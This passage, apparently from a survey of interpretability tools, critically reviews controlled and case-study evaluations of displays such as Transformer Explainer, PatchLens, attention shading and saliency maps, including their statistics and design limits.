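An attribution graph gives users a more specific prediction to test than a feature label does. In the Dallas example, the graph shows Texas as a step between Dallas and Austin. A Neuronpedia user can set the activations in the Texas group to zero and compare the next-token probabilities with the originals. If the graph is correct, "Austin" should become less likely. For a stronger test, the user can also activate a group for California, which should make "Sacramento" more likely.

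The user can run two controls. The first suppresses another group of features, similar in size and activation, that lies off the path in the graph. The second suppresses the Texas group on a prompt about another country's capital. Neither should have much effect. If both change the answer, the edit is probably damaging the model generally. The groups in the first control should be similar in size because suppressing twenty features usually disrupts the model more than suppressing one.

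Users can also check the graph's numbers by intervening on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful attribution's scores to predict the effects of interventions within a stated tolerance. If the graph implies that removing Texas will lower the score for "Austin" by 4, a measured drop of 3.8 would support it. A drop of 1 would mean that the graph overstates this route or that the rest of the model compensates. The user also needs to know whether the software held the attention weights fixed during the edit, because the graph treats them as fixed but they would change in an ordinary run.

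### Edits outside the model's normal range

The second condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is that training must have covered the kind of change used in the test. Few tests on ordinary models meet this condition, because training rarely includes edited states. Even a patch creates an unusual combination, with the state for "Tower" following the first three pieces of "Colosseum". But each of those states occurs normally in its own prompt, whereas a steering control can create a state unlike any the model has produced.

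Negative strengths can easily push a feature outside its normal range. In the usual kind of sparse autoencoder, a feature's activation is never below zero. If a plant feature has an activation of 6 and its direction has length 1, a strength of −6 removes it, but a strength of −20 leaves −14. A change in the text at −20 might have nothing to do with the absence of plants.

Large positive strengths weaken everything else in the state. Suppose the state has a length of 100 and the user adds a vector at right angles to it. Before the next attention or MLP block reads the state, the model rescales it to a standard length. The original part then keeps this share of its previous size:

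$$\frac{100}{\sqrt{100^2 + s^2}}$$

At a strength of 10 the share is 99.5%, but at 300 it is 32%, and the model may lose track of the prompt whichever direction the user chose. The vector added for the unrelated feature in the control must therefore have the same length. A slider could also mark the highest activation the feature reaches in ordinary text, so users know when they have gone beyond it.

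### Where the information is stored

A patch that succeeds at layer 20 would probably also succeed at layer 19 or 21, because the residual stream carries each state forward and adds to it. Its success therefore does not show that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 20. Earlier layers may have already retrieved the location, or later layers may derive it from the landmark's identity.

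The patch shows that a foreign state at position 5 can override "Rome", but not that the original answer depends on that position. The first three pieces of "Colosseum" are still in the prompt and may be enough to produce "Rome" if the state at position 5 doesn't favor another answer. Replacing the state at "um" with an average over many unrelated prompts could test this. If the answer is still "Rome", the model has another source for it.

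Users can also mislead themselves by trying many cells and remembering the one that worked. A screenshot of a single patched grid doesn't show whether 1 or 30 of 40 attempts succeeded. PatchLens keeps a history of prompts, and a similar record of patches, including those with no effect, would help.

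## Controlled studies with learners

Beginners can use an interactive display and still misunderstand how a chatbot writes. To find out whether a display teaches anything, researchers randomly assign people to different learning materials and then give everyone the same test. Only a few such experiments concern language models. The best-known tool tested this way is Transformer Explainer, a free website. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *Transformer Explainer* and report over 490,000 users in more than 200 countries.

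### A flow diagram of GPT-2

The website runs GPT-2 small in the user's browser and draws it as a left-to-right flow diagram. A vertical bar represents each token's vector, and coloured bands carry the vector from one component to the next. The width of a band shows how many entries the vector has, so the bands widen in the MLP, where 768 entries become 3,072. At the attention step, the bands divide into blue for queries, red for keys and a third colour for the vectors that the head moves. The attention weights are purple because they combine the blue queries with the red keys.

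The screen shows only one layer and one head at a time. The other heads appear as a stack of cards, and an animation plays when the user moves to the next head. This keeps the diagram simple but makes heads harder to compare.

Clicking a component opens it and fades the rest of the diagram. Inside the attention component, the user sees the matrix of dot products between queries and keys, then the same matrix after it is scaled and later tokens are hidden, and finally the attention weights. Pointing at a cell shows its value. This follows Shneiderman's sequence, except that the overview shows each kind of component in the model rather than every individual one.

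The last component shows how the software chooses the next token. It first divides each token's score $z_i$ by a number $T$, called the temperature, and then converts the results into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

With the earlier scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "Rome", "Paris" and "the", "Rome" has a probability of 0.67 at a temperature of 1, 0.87 at 0.5 and 0.51 at 2. It ranks first at all three temperatures. A slider that redraws the probabilities is a good way to show that temperature, often called a "creativity" setting, only makes them more or less even. Users can also restrict the choice to the $k$ most probable tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds $p$ (top-p).

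A card in the corner of the tool contains a 20-page guided tour. Each page explains one idea, highlights the relevant part of the diagram and often prompts the user to click something or move a slider. Cho and colleagues added the tour after 145 people compared an earlier version of the tool with a blog post. Although 74% preferred the tool, some found it hard to get started.

### Transformer Explainer against a blog post and a video

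For the main experiment, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who were interested in how text generation works but said they knew little about generative AI. They randomly assigned each person to Transformer Explainer, Jay Alammar's blog post on GPT-2 or a popular video series by 3Blue1Brown. The researchers cut irrelevant material from the resources, which then took about 30 minutes each to explore. Participants could spend up to 45 minutes.

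A closed-book quiz followed, with seven multiple-choice questions on six learning objectives:

1. How GPT-2 generates text one token at a time.
2. The overall architecture.
3. How text becomes tokens and vectors.
4. How attention works, including why a layer has several heads (two questions).
5. What the MLP does.
6. How output probabilities and sampling settings work.

The Transformer Explainer group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five out of seven. The table compares its results with those of the other two groups.

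| Measure | Compared with the blog | Compared with the video |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz accuracy | Higher (p = 0.021) | Higher (p = 0.021) |
| Self-rated understanding | Higher (p = 0.006) | Comparable |
| Learning experience | Higher (p = 0.026) | Higher (p = 0.033) |
| Mental demand | Lower (p = 0.044) | Comparable |

Cho and colleagues report p-values, not effect sizes, but effect sizes can be roughly estimated from them. With 30 people in each group, the quiz result corresponds to an advantage of about half a standard deviation. The 95% interval would run from just above zero to about one standard deviation, so the benefit could be anywhere from hardly noticeable to large.

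The tests were also one-sided, so they could detect only results in the tool's favour. Two-sided tests would double the p-values. The p-value for the quiz results would then be 0.042, still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but those for learning experience and mental demand would all be above it.

The results for individual objectives are weaker. Transformer Explainer participants did significantly better than the video group on architecture and than the blog group on output probabilities. Their advantage on attention fell just short of significance against both groups (p = 0.056). Cho and colleagues nevertheless write in a caption that the tool led to significantly higher scores than both alternatives "across all learning objectives".

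They also point out that scores were comparatively low on the MLP, the only objective without its own interactive elements, and conclude that interaction contributes to learning. This is plausible, but the MLP question may have been harder. A better test would be whether the tool's advantage over the blog and the video was smaller on that question than on the others.

People who watched the video rated their understanding about as highly as the Transformer Explainer group did, but scored significantly lower on the quiz. This is the most useful finding for other evaluations, because self-ratings alone would have made the video look as good as the tool. One viewer gave a rating of 4 out of 5, then admitted to not remembering the details when the quiz began.

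A weakness is that Cho and colleagues excluded 38 of the 128 participants. Some had rushed the quiz or spent five minutes or less with the material. Others had failed at least two of three simple questions about the resource they had used, such as one about the range of the temperature slider. These checks are reasonable, but the questions differed between groups. If one set was harder, it would have removed more of the weaker learners from that group and raised its average.

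### Two earlier comparisons

*TransforLearn*, by Gao, Shao and colleagues (2024), describes an earlier tool for learning about transformers. The tool uses a translation model, in which one half processes an English sentence and the other half produces the translation. Users can start from the architecture and open its components, or start from the translation and see what the model does at each step. Gao and colleagues based the design on interviews with two lecturers and a survey of 25 students who had already studied transformers. The students had struggled with topics such as the attention calculations and how data changes shape between components.

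According to Lincroft and colleagues, TransforLearn users answered most conceptual questions more accurately than readers of a blog tutorial, and were significantly faster on several. They regard this as early evidence that opening individual components helps people learn. The result also makes it less likely that Transformer Explainer succeeded mainly because of its continuous flow diagram, which TransforLearn lacks. But both tools differ from a blog in so many ways that neither result can be credited to a single feature.

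In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of interaction. They used four of Google's interactive articles, on language models, fairness, diversity and the assumptions behind datasets. For each topic, they randomly assigned about 150 people to the interactive article, to a PDF with the same explanations but no simulations, or to no tutorial. The final sample had 605 people. In the article on language models, readers hide a word in a sentence and see how the model's suggestions for it change as they edit the words around it.

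The test questions were about real incidents involving AI, such as a recruiting tool that ranked women lower. Participants had to identify the problem and choose ways to reduce it. The questions therefore tested judgement about AI in society, and someone could answer them well without knowing what an attention head is.

Across all topics, the difference between the interactive articles and the PDFs was not significant, though results varied by measure. On diversity, for example, scores for choosing solutions rose more with the interactive article (from 0.65 to 0.86) than with the PDF (from 0.62 to 0.74). Scores for identifying problems with datasets rose more with the PDF (from 0.37 to 0.70, compared with 0.46 to 0.65 for the interactive article).

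Scores on the language model topic fell somewhat in all three groups. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to learn about because their behaviour is probabilistic and less intuitive. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that the article's representation of the model may be the problem. But neither suggestion explains why scores also fell among people who took the two tests back to back with no tutorial. The most likely reason is that the second set of questions was harder, in which case the decline is a poor measure of how well anyone learned.

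People who used the interactive article on language models rated their own general AI abilities at 3.56 out of 5 beforehand and 3.77 afterwards, a rise of 0.21. The PDF group's ratings rose by 0.15.

Researchers are also trying other ways to teach beginners. *AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) animates recorded runs of several models, while the website LLM Visualization walks users through a tiny model in 3D. Two other projects teach people about training. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026) describes a first-year computing course in Finland in which students trained a small language model in their browsers. The researchers sorted the students' explanations of why models produce strange or incorrect text into eight categories, but did not set out to measure how much each student learned. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people play the part of the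 model, choose the next token and see the loss fall when they choose well. The designers picked the probabilities and losses for teaching, and the study examines whether this kind of lesson affects persuasion.

### How PatchLens developed

Lincroft and colleagues began PatchLens with a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, ten of whom were unfamiliar or barely familiar with heat maps. The students ran Llama-3.1-8B from a programming notebook and used the logit lens to investigate their own questions. Ten students finished, and nine of them found something potentially interesting but struggled to tell whether it would hold for other prompts. One student produced more graphs than there was time to read.

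Many students were surprised that the model makes a prediction at every position, and discussing this took up much of the session. Afterwards, some felt more able to explain how a model generates text, while others, who had been the most confident at the start, felt less able. One, who had a computer science background, wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work". Lincroft and colleagues interpret this as people recognising the limits of their knowledge. They may be right, because the same students were making competent observations, but without a knowledge test we can't distinguish this from ordinary confusion.

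Ten more philosophy students piloted the first complete version, and nine of them completed the System Usability Scale. This ten-statement questionnaire gives a score from 0 to 100, with 68 a common benchmark for acceptable usability. Their scores averaged 51.9 and ranged from 32.5 to 75. The students could operate the interface but didn't know what to do next without outside help, so Lincroft and colleagues moved the guidance into the software.

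### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and at least a moderate interest in how language tools work. The final sample had 61 people, with 32 assigned to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer. After using their tool, participants answered thirteen multiple-choice questions on nine learning objectives.

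| Measure | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 | −1.22 (−2.78 to 0.34) |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 | Cliff's δ −0.38 (−0.61 to −0.12) |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 | |

Guessing every answer would yield about three correct, so both groups knew a good deal by the end. Nobody took the knowledge test beforehand, and 52 of the 61 participants already used generative AI at least several times a week, so it is unknown how much of this they learned from the tools.

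The test covered only material that both tools could teach, such as how a chatbot can "remember" an earlier conversation and what it means when a model writes that it is 99% sure of something false. It had no questions about what the logit lens or activation patching can show. The test was therefore fair to Transformer Explainer but left out most of what makes PatchLens different.

One question was less fair to PatchLens users. It asked what changes inside a model when a prompt includes three labelled examples. Three of the four answers, including the correct one, mentioned the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. Transformer Explainer uses this term but the PatchLens tutorial doesn't, so PatchLens users might have understood the idea without recognising the term. Dropping the question reduces the difference from 1.22 to 0.91, about a quarter.

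The groups also differed at the start. People assigned to Transformer Explainer were more interested in learning about AI, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. People assigned to PatchLens had seen more about AI in the media and used AI somewhat more often. Adjusting for the two largest imbalances barely changed the result (−1.28). Including six people whom Lincroft and colleagues had excluded, mostly for retaking the screening survey until they qualified, reduced the difference to −0.54. All of these estimates favour Transformer Explainer, but their size depends heavily on whether those six people are included.

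#### Self-ratings and accuracy

The two groups rated their understanding almost equally, at 3.45 out of 5 for PatchLens and 3.30 for Transformer Explainer, but the PatchLens group was less accurate (57% versus 67%). Lincroft and colleagues converted the ratings to percentages, with 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%, to compare them with accuracy. On this scale, PatchLens users' ratings exceeded their accuracy on six of the nine objectives, and Transformer Explainer users' ratings did so on one.

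This doesn't establish that PatchLens makes people overconfident. A rating of 3 doesn't mean that someone expects to answer half the questions correctly, so any cutoff for overconfidence is arbitrary. The ratings also hardly differed between the groups, so most of the contrast comes from the difference in accuracy, which is uncertain. In both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.44 and 0.52.

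#### Prompts of their own

PatchLens users ran 211 different prompts and Transformer Explainer users ran 27, a difference too large to be due to chance. But the display may not be the reason, because the two tools start users off differently. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial supplies 18 prompts. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already loaded, and nine of its 29 users never ran anything else. Of the 27 prompts its users ran, 26 added words to that sentence.

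Many PatchLens users copied the form of a tutorial prompt and changed its content. In one tutorial prompt, the user claims to have mentioned a favourite colour earlier and leaves the model to name it. The model can only guess, because it has only the prompt. One participant replaced the colour with a kind of pet, and also tried asking the model for their mother's name. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that the questions a tool has shown people how to ask matter more than the questions it permits. Participants in Cho and colleagues' earlier study rated entering their own text as one of Transformer Explainer's most useful features, but the PatchLens result adds that people can value a control and still rarely use it.

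#### Mental demand and usability

Cliff's δ compares every person in one group with every person in the other. A value of −0.38 means that the share of pairs in which the PatchLens user gave the lower rating was 38 percentage points larger than the share in which the Transformer Explainer user did. Ten of the 32 PatchLens users rated mental demand below 7, compared with two of the 29 Transformer Explainer users.

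Learners may find a display less demanding because it is clear or because it gives them less to learn. PatchLens introduces very few technical terms, while Transformer Explainer covers embeddings, attention heads and sampling settings. In their written comments, 45% of Transformer Explainer users mentioned unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge, compared with about 10% of PatchLens users. PatchLens users more often had trouble operating the interface (34% compared with 10%). The lighter load with PatchLens may therefore come from its choice of material, and it didn't lead to higher scores.

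Neither tool reached the usability benchmark of 68. PatchLens scored 59.1, higher than in the pilot, but the two studies had different participants and conditions, so the improvement may not be due to the redesign.

### Why an inconclusive result is not equality

Lincroft and colleagues call the knowledge comparison inconclusive and say it doesn't show the tools to be equivalent. The interval includes both no difference and a difference of −2.5 questions, which would be a substantial advantage for Transformer Explainer. The data are evidence against PatchLens being better by more than about a third of a question.

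The study could reliably detect only large differences. With this many participants, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions, but only about a 50% chance of detecting one of 1.5 questions. The result would therefore often be non-significant even if one tool taught noticeably more.

To show that two tools are equally good, researchers have to decide the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. A teacher might consider a difference of one question out of thirteen unimportant. With that margin and the spread of scores in this study, researchers would need about 320 people, about five times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the tools really were equal.

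Unlike Lincroft and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues mistakenly treat a non-significant difference between scores on the topic people had studied and scores on other topics as evidence that people transferred what they learned. Scores would also match if people had learned nothing about either. For the interactive article on language models, the difference was 0.00, but scores on that topic had fallen. A more convincing result is that, among people with similar scores on their own topic, those with no tutorial did worse on other topics than those who used an interactive article.

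Their main comparison between interactive articles and PDFs is more informative than the PatchLens result because it is much more precise. After adjusting for earlier scores, the PDF groups scored 0.01 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.03. The true difference could therefore range from the PDFs being about 7 percentage points worse to 5 points better. A large average benefit from the simulations is unlikely, at least on these questions, but a modest one is still possible.

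### What changed besides the display

An experiment with random assignment can show that one set of materials led to better scores than another. It can show that the display caused the difference only if the materials were otherwise the same, and in these studies they mostly weren't.

| Comparison | Content | Time | Vocabulary | Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Explainer, blog and video (Cho and colleagues) | Same objectives, different explanations and examples | Similar amount of material, with the same upper limit | Each author's own | Interactive tour, written text or narration |
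| Interactive article and PDF (Zhao and colleagues) | Same explanations, without the simulations in the PDF | Five-minute minimum for the interactive article | Mostly the same | Feedback from the simulations in one version |
| PatchLens and Transformer Explainer (Lincroft and colleagues) | How one prediction forms, or how the architecture works | About an hour for each, including surveys | Few technical terms, or many | Nine units with 18 prompts, or a 20-page tour |

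In the first comparison, the guided tour may have been as important as the diagram. Transformer Explainer users rated the tour the most useful feature, ahead of the flow-based design, and one said they relied on it heavily to track their progress. The gap in quiz scores might have been smaller if Cho and colleagues had added an equally good tour to the blog post.

The quiz may also have favoured the tool. Cho and colleagues chose the six objectives with three instructors, two of whom co-authored the paper and all of whom had advised on the tool's design. They restricted the questions to ideas that all three resources covered, but a resource could cover an idea with anything from one sentence to an interactive control. The quiz includes questions on temperature and top-k sampling, which each have their own control in Transformer Explainer.

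The last comparison changes the subject matter as well as the display, so even a decisive result could mean that people find architecture easier to learn than intermediate states, or that a long list of terms helps with multiple-choice questions. Lincroft and colleagues acknowledge that their design changed many properties at once without isolating any.

Transformer Explainer would suit a more controlled experiment because its parts are easy to separate. One group could use the full tool, a second could use it without the tour, and a third could read the tour beside still images of the diagram. All three would see the same text and examples, spend the same amount of time and take the same quiz. Comparing the first group with the third would measure the benefit of interaction, and comparing the first with the second would measure the benefit of guidance. A fourth version could test small multiples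 directly by showing all 12 heads of a layer together instead of as a stack of cards, preferably with a question that requires comparing heads.

### After the lesson

Cho et al. and Lincroft et al. tested people immediately after a single session, so neither experiment shows what learners remember a month later or whether they use chatbots differently.

The other evidence that Lincroft and colleagues cite on this point is mixed. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how a language model works and where it fails did not stop people from accepting its incorrect recommendations, and made them more likely to ignore correct ones. Clerc and colleagues found that students were better at rewording their questions and judging the answers after a two-hour workshop. The workshop was longer than the lesson and focused on how students use these systems, so its success doesn't show that learning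 about a model's internals would have the same effect.

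## Studies with analysts and domain experts

A study can measure whether physicians and interpretability researchers answer their own questions better with a display, but asking them whether it seemed helpful is much easier. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked this of five medical experts from different specialties.

### Attention weights in medical abstracts

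The experts sorted research articles by study design, such as systematic review or randomised controlled trial. They worked on Epistemonikos, a non-profit platform for evidence-based medicine, with a browser extension that added output from XLNet to each abstract. XLNet is a transformer, which the researchers had trained further on nearly 400,000 articles. The extension showed the predicted study type, its probability, and how much attention each word received.

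Three conditions marked attention to a word with a darker background, darker type, or a longer bar beneath it. A fourth showed the abstract as plain text. Each expert classified 200 articles and rated, from 1 to 5, how helpful the marked words and the predicted probability were.

The marked words got low ratings in every format, peaking at about 3. Bars got the lowest ratings for every type of article. They averaged 1.75 for systematic reviews, compared with 2.58 for backgrounds, and 1.62 for randomised trials, compared with 2.34 for darker type. The predicted probability averaged above 4 throughout, and the format of the marked words did not significantly affect its rating.

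This contrast doesn't show that a probability explains a prediction better than attention does. XLNet classified about 97% of test articles correctly, so an expert who accepted its label would rarely be wrong, and the marked words could add little. The experts may have valued the probability because it helped them decide when to accept the label. If the study's articles resembled the test set, the model would have been wrong on about 30 of the 1,000. Carvallo and colleagues measured only perceived helpfulness. They don't report how many of these errors the experts caught, how accurate the experts were overall, or how long they took.

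The low ratings also apply to one particular summary of attention. The extension took the weights from XLNet's final layer and averaged them over the heads:

$$w_j = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_j^{(h)}$$

Here $a_j^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to word $j$, and $H$ is the number of heads. Suppose there are 12 heads, and one gives "randomised" a weight of 0.60 while each of the others gives it 0.01. The average is 0.059. A word that gets 0.06 from all 12 heads would have almost the same shade, although no head gives it a large weight. The experts might have found a single well-chosen head or an earlier layer more helpful, but the study didn't test either.

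A thousand ratings from five people also contain much less information than a thousand ratings from different people. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between experts, for instance because some are more generous. For estimating the average rating, the equivalent number of independent ratings is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + 199\rho}$$

With a $\rho$ of only 0.1, this is 48. Comparisons between formats have a similar problem because physicians may prefer different formats. Even if all five experts preferred backgrounds to bars, a two-sided sign test, which counts each person once, would give a p-value of 0.06. The paper reports a two-way ANOVA of the ratings but mentions no adjustment for who gave them.

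The experts also completed the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, and the table gives their average scores. Carvallo and colleagues treat higher scores as better on the performance scale and worse on all the other scales.

| | Plain text | Background | Darker type | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 46.1 | 37.2 | 49.1 | 48.5 |
| Physical demand | 25.3 | 24.4 | 35.1 | 35.4 |
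| Time pressure | 44.2 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 52.5 |
| Perceived performance | 61.6 | 55.3 | 50.6 | 59.1 |
| Effort | 49.7 | 42.4 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| Frustration | 27.8 | 30.3 | 43.3 | 49.4 |

The experts reported the lowest mental demand and effort with backgrounds, but they felt least frustrated with plain text and thought they performed best with it. Carvallo and colleagues suggest this is because the experts were used to the normal site. Most standard deviations are above 20 points, so with five people, gaps of 7 to 9 points in mental demand and effort could easily be due to chance.

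In a second phase, the experts could choose their own format or turn the marking off. The paper doesn't report their choices, which would have been better evidence of preference than ratings.

### How readers misjudge shaded words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people read the shades correctly. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from reviews, with each word in a shade of red that supposedly represented its importance to a model. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so on average they were unrelated to a word's length or meaning.

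The researchers then fitted a statistical model that treats each rating as the result of a hidden score:

$$\eta = f_1(\text{shade}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{order}) + \dots + u_{\text{person}} + v_{\text{sentence}}$$

A higher $\eta$ makes a higher rating more likely. The terms $u$ and $v$ allow for generous raters and unusual sentences. If people responded only to the shade, every function except $f_1$ would be flat.

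The shade had by far the strongest influence on ratings, but several other factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length up to about eight characters and then fell. They were lower for words in longer sentences and rose gradually over the session. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings, which suggests that people were partly rating how much they would have relied on each word themselves. One worker gave a full stop a 3 because it seemed unimportant, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

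In a German version with 25 people and a fact-checking task, word length, sentence length and order again affected the ratings. Word length also affected the ratings in a third experiment, where the shades came from integrated gradients, a common method for estimating each word's effect on a prediction. None of the experiments used attention weights, but a shade looks the same whichever method is used to compute it.

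The third experiment also tested two remedies. One replaced the shading with vertical bars in a strip separate from the text, where the top stood for 1 and the bottom for 0. The other used the results of the first experiment to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened their shading to compensate. Each of the 60 participants rated 50 sentences with ordinary shading, 50 with corrected shading and 50 with bars.

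Bars removed the effect of word length. Corrected shading didn't, and it introduced a different length bias. It did flatten the effect of order, but order had no significant effect with ordinary shading in this experiment, so there may have been little to correct. Neither remedy removed most of the other distortions. People shown bars still judged a word relative to the rest of the sentence, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed end points to prevent this.

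Another drawback of corrected shading is that two words with the same score can have different shades, so readers can no longer use the legend to look up a value. The correction also removes only part of the bias it is meant to counter.

The shading of neighbouring words also affects how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), 100 crowdworkers rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random shades, a dark "New" made "York" seem more important if "York" had a medium shade. When a word didn't form a phrase with its neighbour, a dark neighbour made it seem less important. With scores from a real saliency method, the effect within phrases came from the neighbour on the right instead of the left, so the pattern is not settled. Jacovi and colleagues present the result only as proof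 that such effects exist. Displays that shade each token separately might be more prone to these effects, because people read the pieces of a word together, but the experiment shaded only whole words.

### Why people can prefer the less accurate display

A physician looking for a phrase such as "randomly assigned" wants it to stand out, and a dark background does this without drawing the eye away from the words. Bars make it easier to tell a weight of 0.4 from one of 0.5, but that hardly matters when classifying an article. Carvallo and colleagues consider their result contrary to the principle, which designers usually follow, that the most important data should have the encoding people judge most accurately, since people judge length more accurately than darkness. But that principle is about reading values, which nobody asked the experts to do.

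People's preferences also don't reflect errors they can't see. Suppose "randomised" has a background opacity of 0.3 and "RCT" has an opacity of 1. The words are ten and three characters wide, so their backgrounds contain the same total amount of colour ($0.3 \times 10 = 1 \times 3$). The fall in ratings beyond eight characters shows that people don't simply add up the colour. But a reader who does overrate "randomised" gets no sign of the mistake, so they have no reason to like the display less.

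The two studies also used quite different bars. Schuff and colleagues gave all their bars a common baseline, which makes lengths easy to compare, whereas horizontal bars beneath words start at different places along the line. If a full bar is as wide as its word, a half-full bar under "randomised" is longer than a full bar under "RCT", so word length again distorts the comparison.

Together, the studies show how people could prefer a format that they read less accurately, but not that these physicians did. Carvallo and colleagues didn't test how accurately the experts read the weights, and Schuff and colleagues didn't ask which format people preferred. Until someone tests both preference and accuracy with the same people, background shading that shows the exact value when the user points at a word is a sensible compromise.

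### Data scientists and faults planted in the data

People with technical training can also trust a display too much. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use one of two popular tools, the GAM charts in InterpretML or the SHAP package. Both tools explained models that predict from tabular data, using charts such as one of how age affects a prediction. Neither showed language model internals.

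The model in this study used data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person had earned more than $50,000. The researchers planted four faults in the data and asked a question about each affected column.

| Fault | How the researchers created it | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Redundant columns | Included education twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
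| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four broad ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |

The participants found the faults in 11 of 44 cases, even though the questions directed them to the right columns. One of the faults, the false ages, made the predictions spike at exactly 38. The participants did better on broader questions. Ten of the 11 participants recognised that data from 1994 might not suit a model for use today.

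Each participant had a printed tutorial, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many noticed suspicious patterns but still leaned towards putting the model into use. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some explanations were deliberately nonsensical. Even then, respondents tended to favour using the model, though more experienced ones did so less. According to Kaur and colleagues, people trusted the tools partly because the tools were publicly available and produced charts. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which practitioners and members of the public misused such tools or trusted them too much.

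Everyone in the observation study used a tool, so the counts don't show whether the charts helped. A data scientist with only the table might have found even fewer faults. The results show that a person can look at a correct chart of a fault and not recognise the fault.

Planting faults would work just as well for testing displays of language models. A researcher could swap the labels of a few features, so that one for legal language appears above passages about cooking, and count how many users notice. Swapped labels would be easy to spot, so the test should also include labels that fit the passages that activate a feature most strongly but not the rest. The test would directly measure whether putting a label next to its examples helps people check it.

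### How researchers evaluate their own tools

Developers of tools for studying language models have mostly used other kinds of evidence. The table covers Dodrio, AttentionViz, ConceptViz and a framework for models that generate text. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the framework, which combines a map of documents, a heat map of each head's importance and a shaded view of one text.

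| Tool | Participants | Tasks | Measures | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodrio (2021) | None besides the developers | Three case studies | Findings | None |
| AttentionViz (2023) | Five researchers on their needs, then four experts on the tool, two of them from the first group | A demonstration and an interview, with no scored tasks | Comments | None |
| Framework for generative models (2023) | An unnamed "user" | Three case studies | Findings | None |
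| ConceptViz (2025) | Two experts in usage scenarios, then 12 students | One set task and one open task | Ten ratings from 1 to 5, and interviews | None |

None of the four evaluations has a comparison condition or reports how accurate or fast people were. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers had done little to evaluate how effective such tools are, and say they plan a user study of Dodrio.

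A successful case study shows that someone can reach a particular finding with the tool. In one Dodrio case study, the developers compared BERT's attention with grammatical relations marked by people and noticed that layer 3 head 9 attends to nouns and related words in many sentences. This agreed with earlier research, and Li, Yang and colleagues also describe their results on summaries and translation as consistent with earlier work. Finding a known pattern is a useful check that the software displays the right numbers. It is weaker evidence that the tool helps with open questions, because the developers could have known roughly what to look for.

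Findings are more impressive when experts did not expect them. AttentionViz revealed that query and key vectors in GPT-2 have mismatched lengths, which none of the interviewed experts could explain. A later paper linked uncontrolled query and key lengths to unstable training in another model. Two of the experts also noticed, without prompting, that GPT-2 attends heavily to the first token. This is some evidence that the pattern is easy to see, although Yeh and colleagues had started the interviews by demonstrating the tool and presenting some of their own findings.

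Interviews are also a good way to find usability problems. One AttentionViz expert worried that showing every head and feature might be overwhelming, and another wanted a quicker way to label heads. A ConceptViz participant found that the map didn't distinguish clearly enough between features relevant to the query and other features. Such problems are worth fixing even if only one person mentions them, so a few interviews can be enough for this purpose.

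### What a case study can't show

A case study can't show that the display caused the finding, because it reports only one success with the display and has no comparison group. Without the display, someone with the same question and the same few hours might have found the mismatched lengths in GPT-2 by computing the average length of the queries and keys, which takes a few lines of code, or might never have thought to compute it. To measure how much the display adds, a study has to compare the share of people who reach a correct answer with it to the share who do so with their usual tools.

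Readers usually can't tell how many patterns the developers looked at before that success, how many turned out to be meaningless, or how long the search took. A screenshot of one successful patch leaves out the same information.

A case study also doesn't establish that its finding is true. Li, Yang and colleagues investigated why a summarisation model invents names. They report that the words contributing most to invented names tend to be common ones such as "the", and that the contributions are more spread out than for correct names. They suggest filtering out words for which the contributions are too spread out. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the case study gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many real names the filter would also remove. In another example, GPT-2 Large chose "antedate" instead of "hasten" when answering a question about people who postpone work. The display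 showed a strong interaction between "postpone" and "antedate", which may explain the error or just reflect how the two words are related.

The ConceptViz study went further by having people other than the developers use the tool. The participants were 12 computer science students who had all taken part in research on language models, but only three had experience in explaining AI. After 20 minutes of training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements, all worded in the tool's favour, such as "It is easy to use the system."

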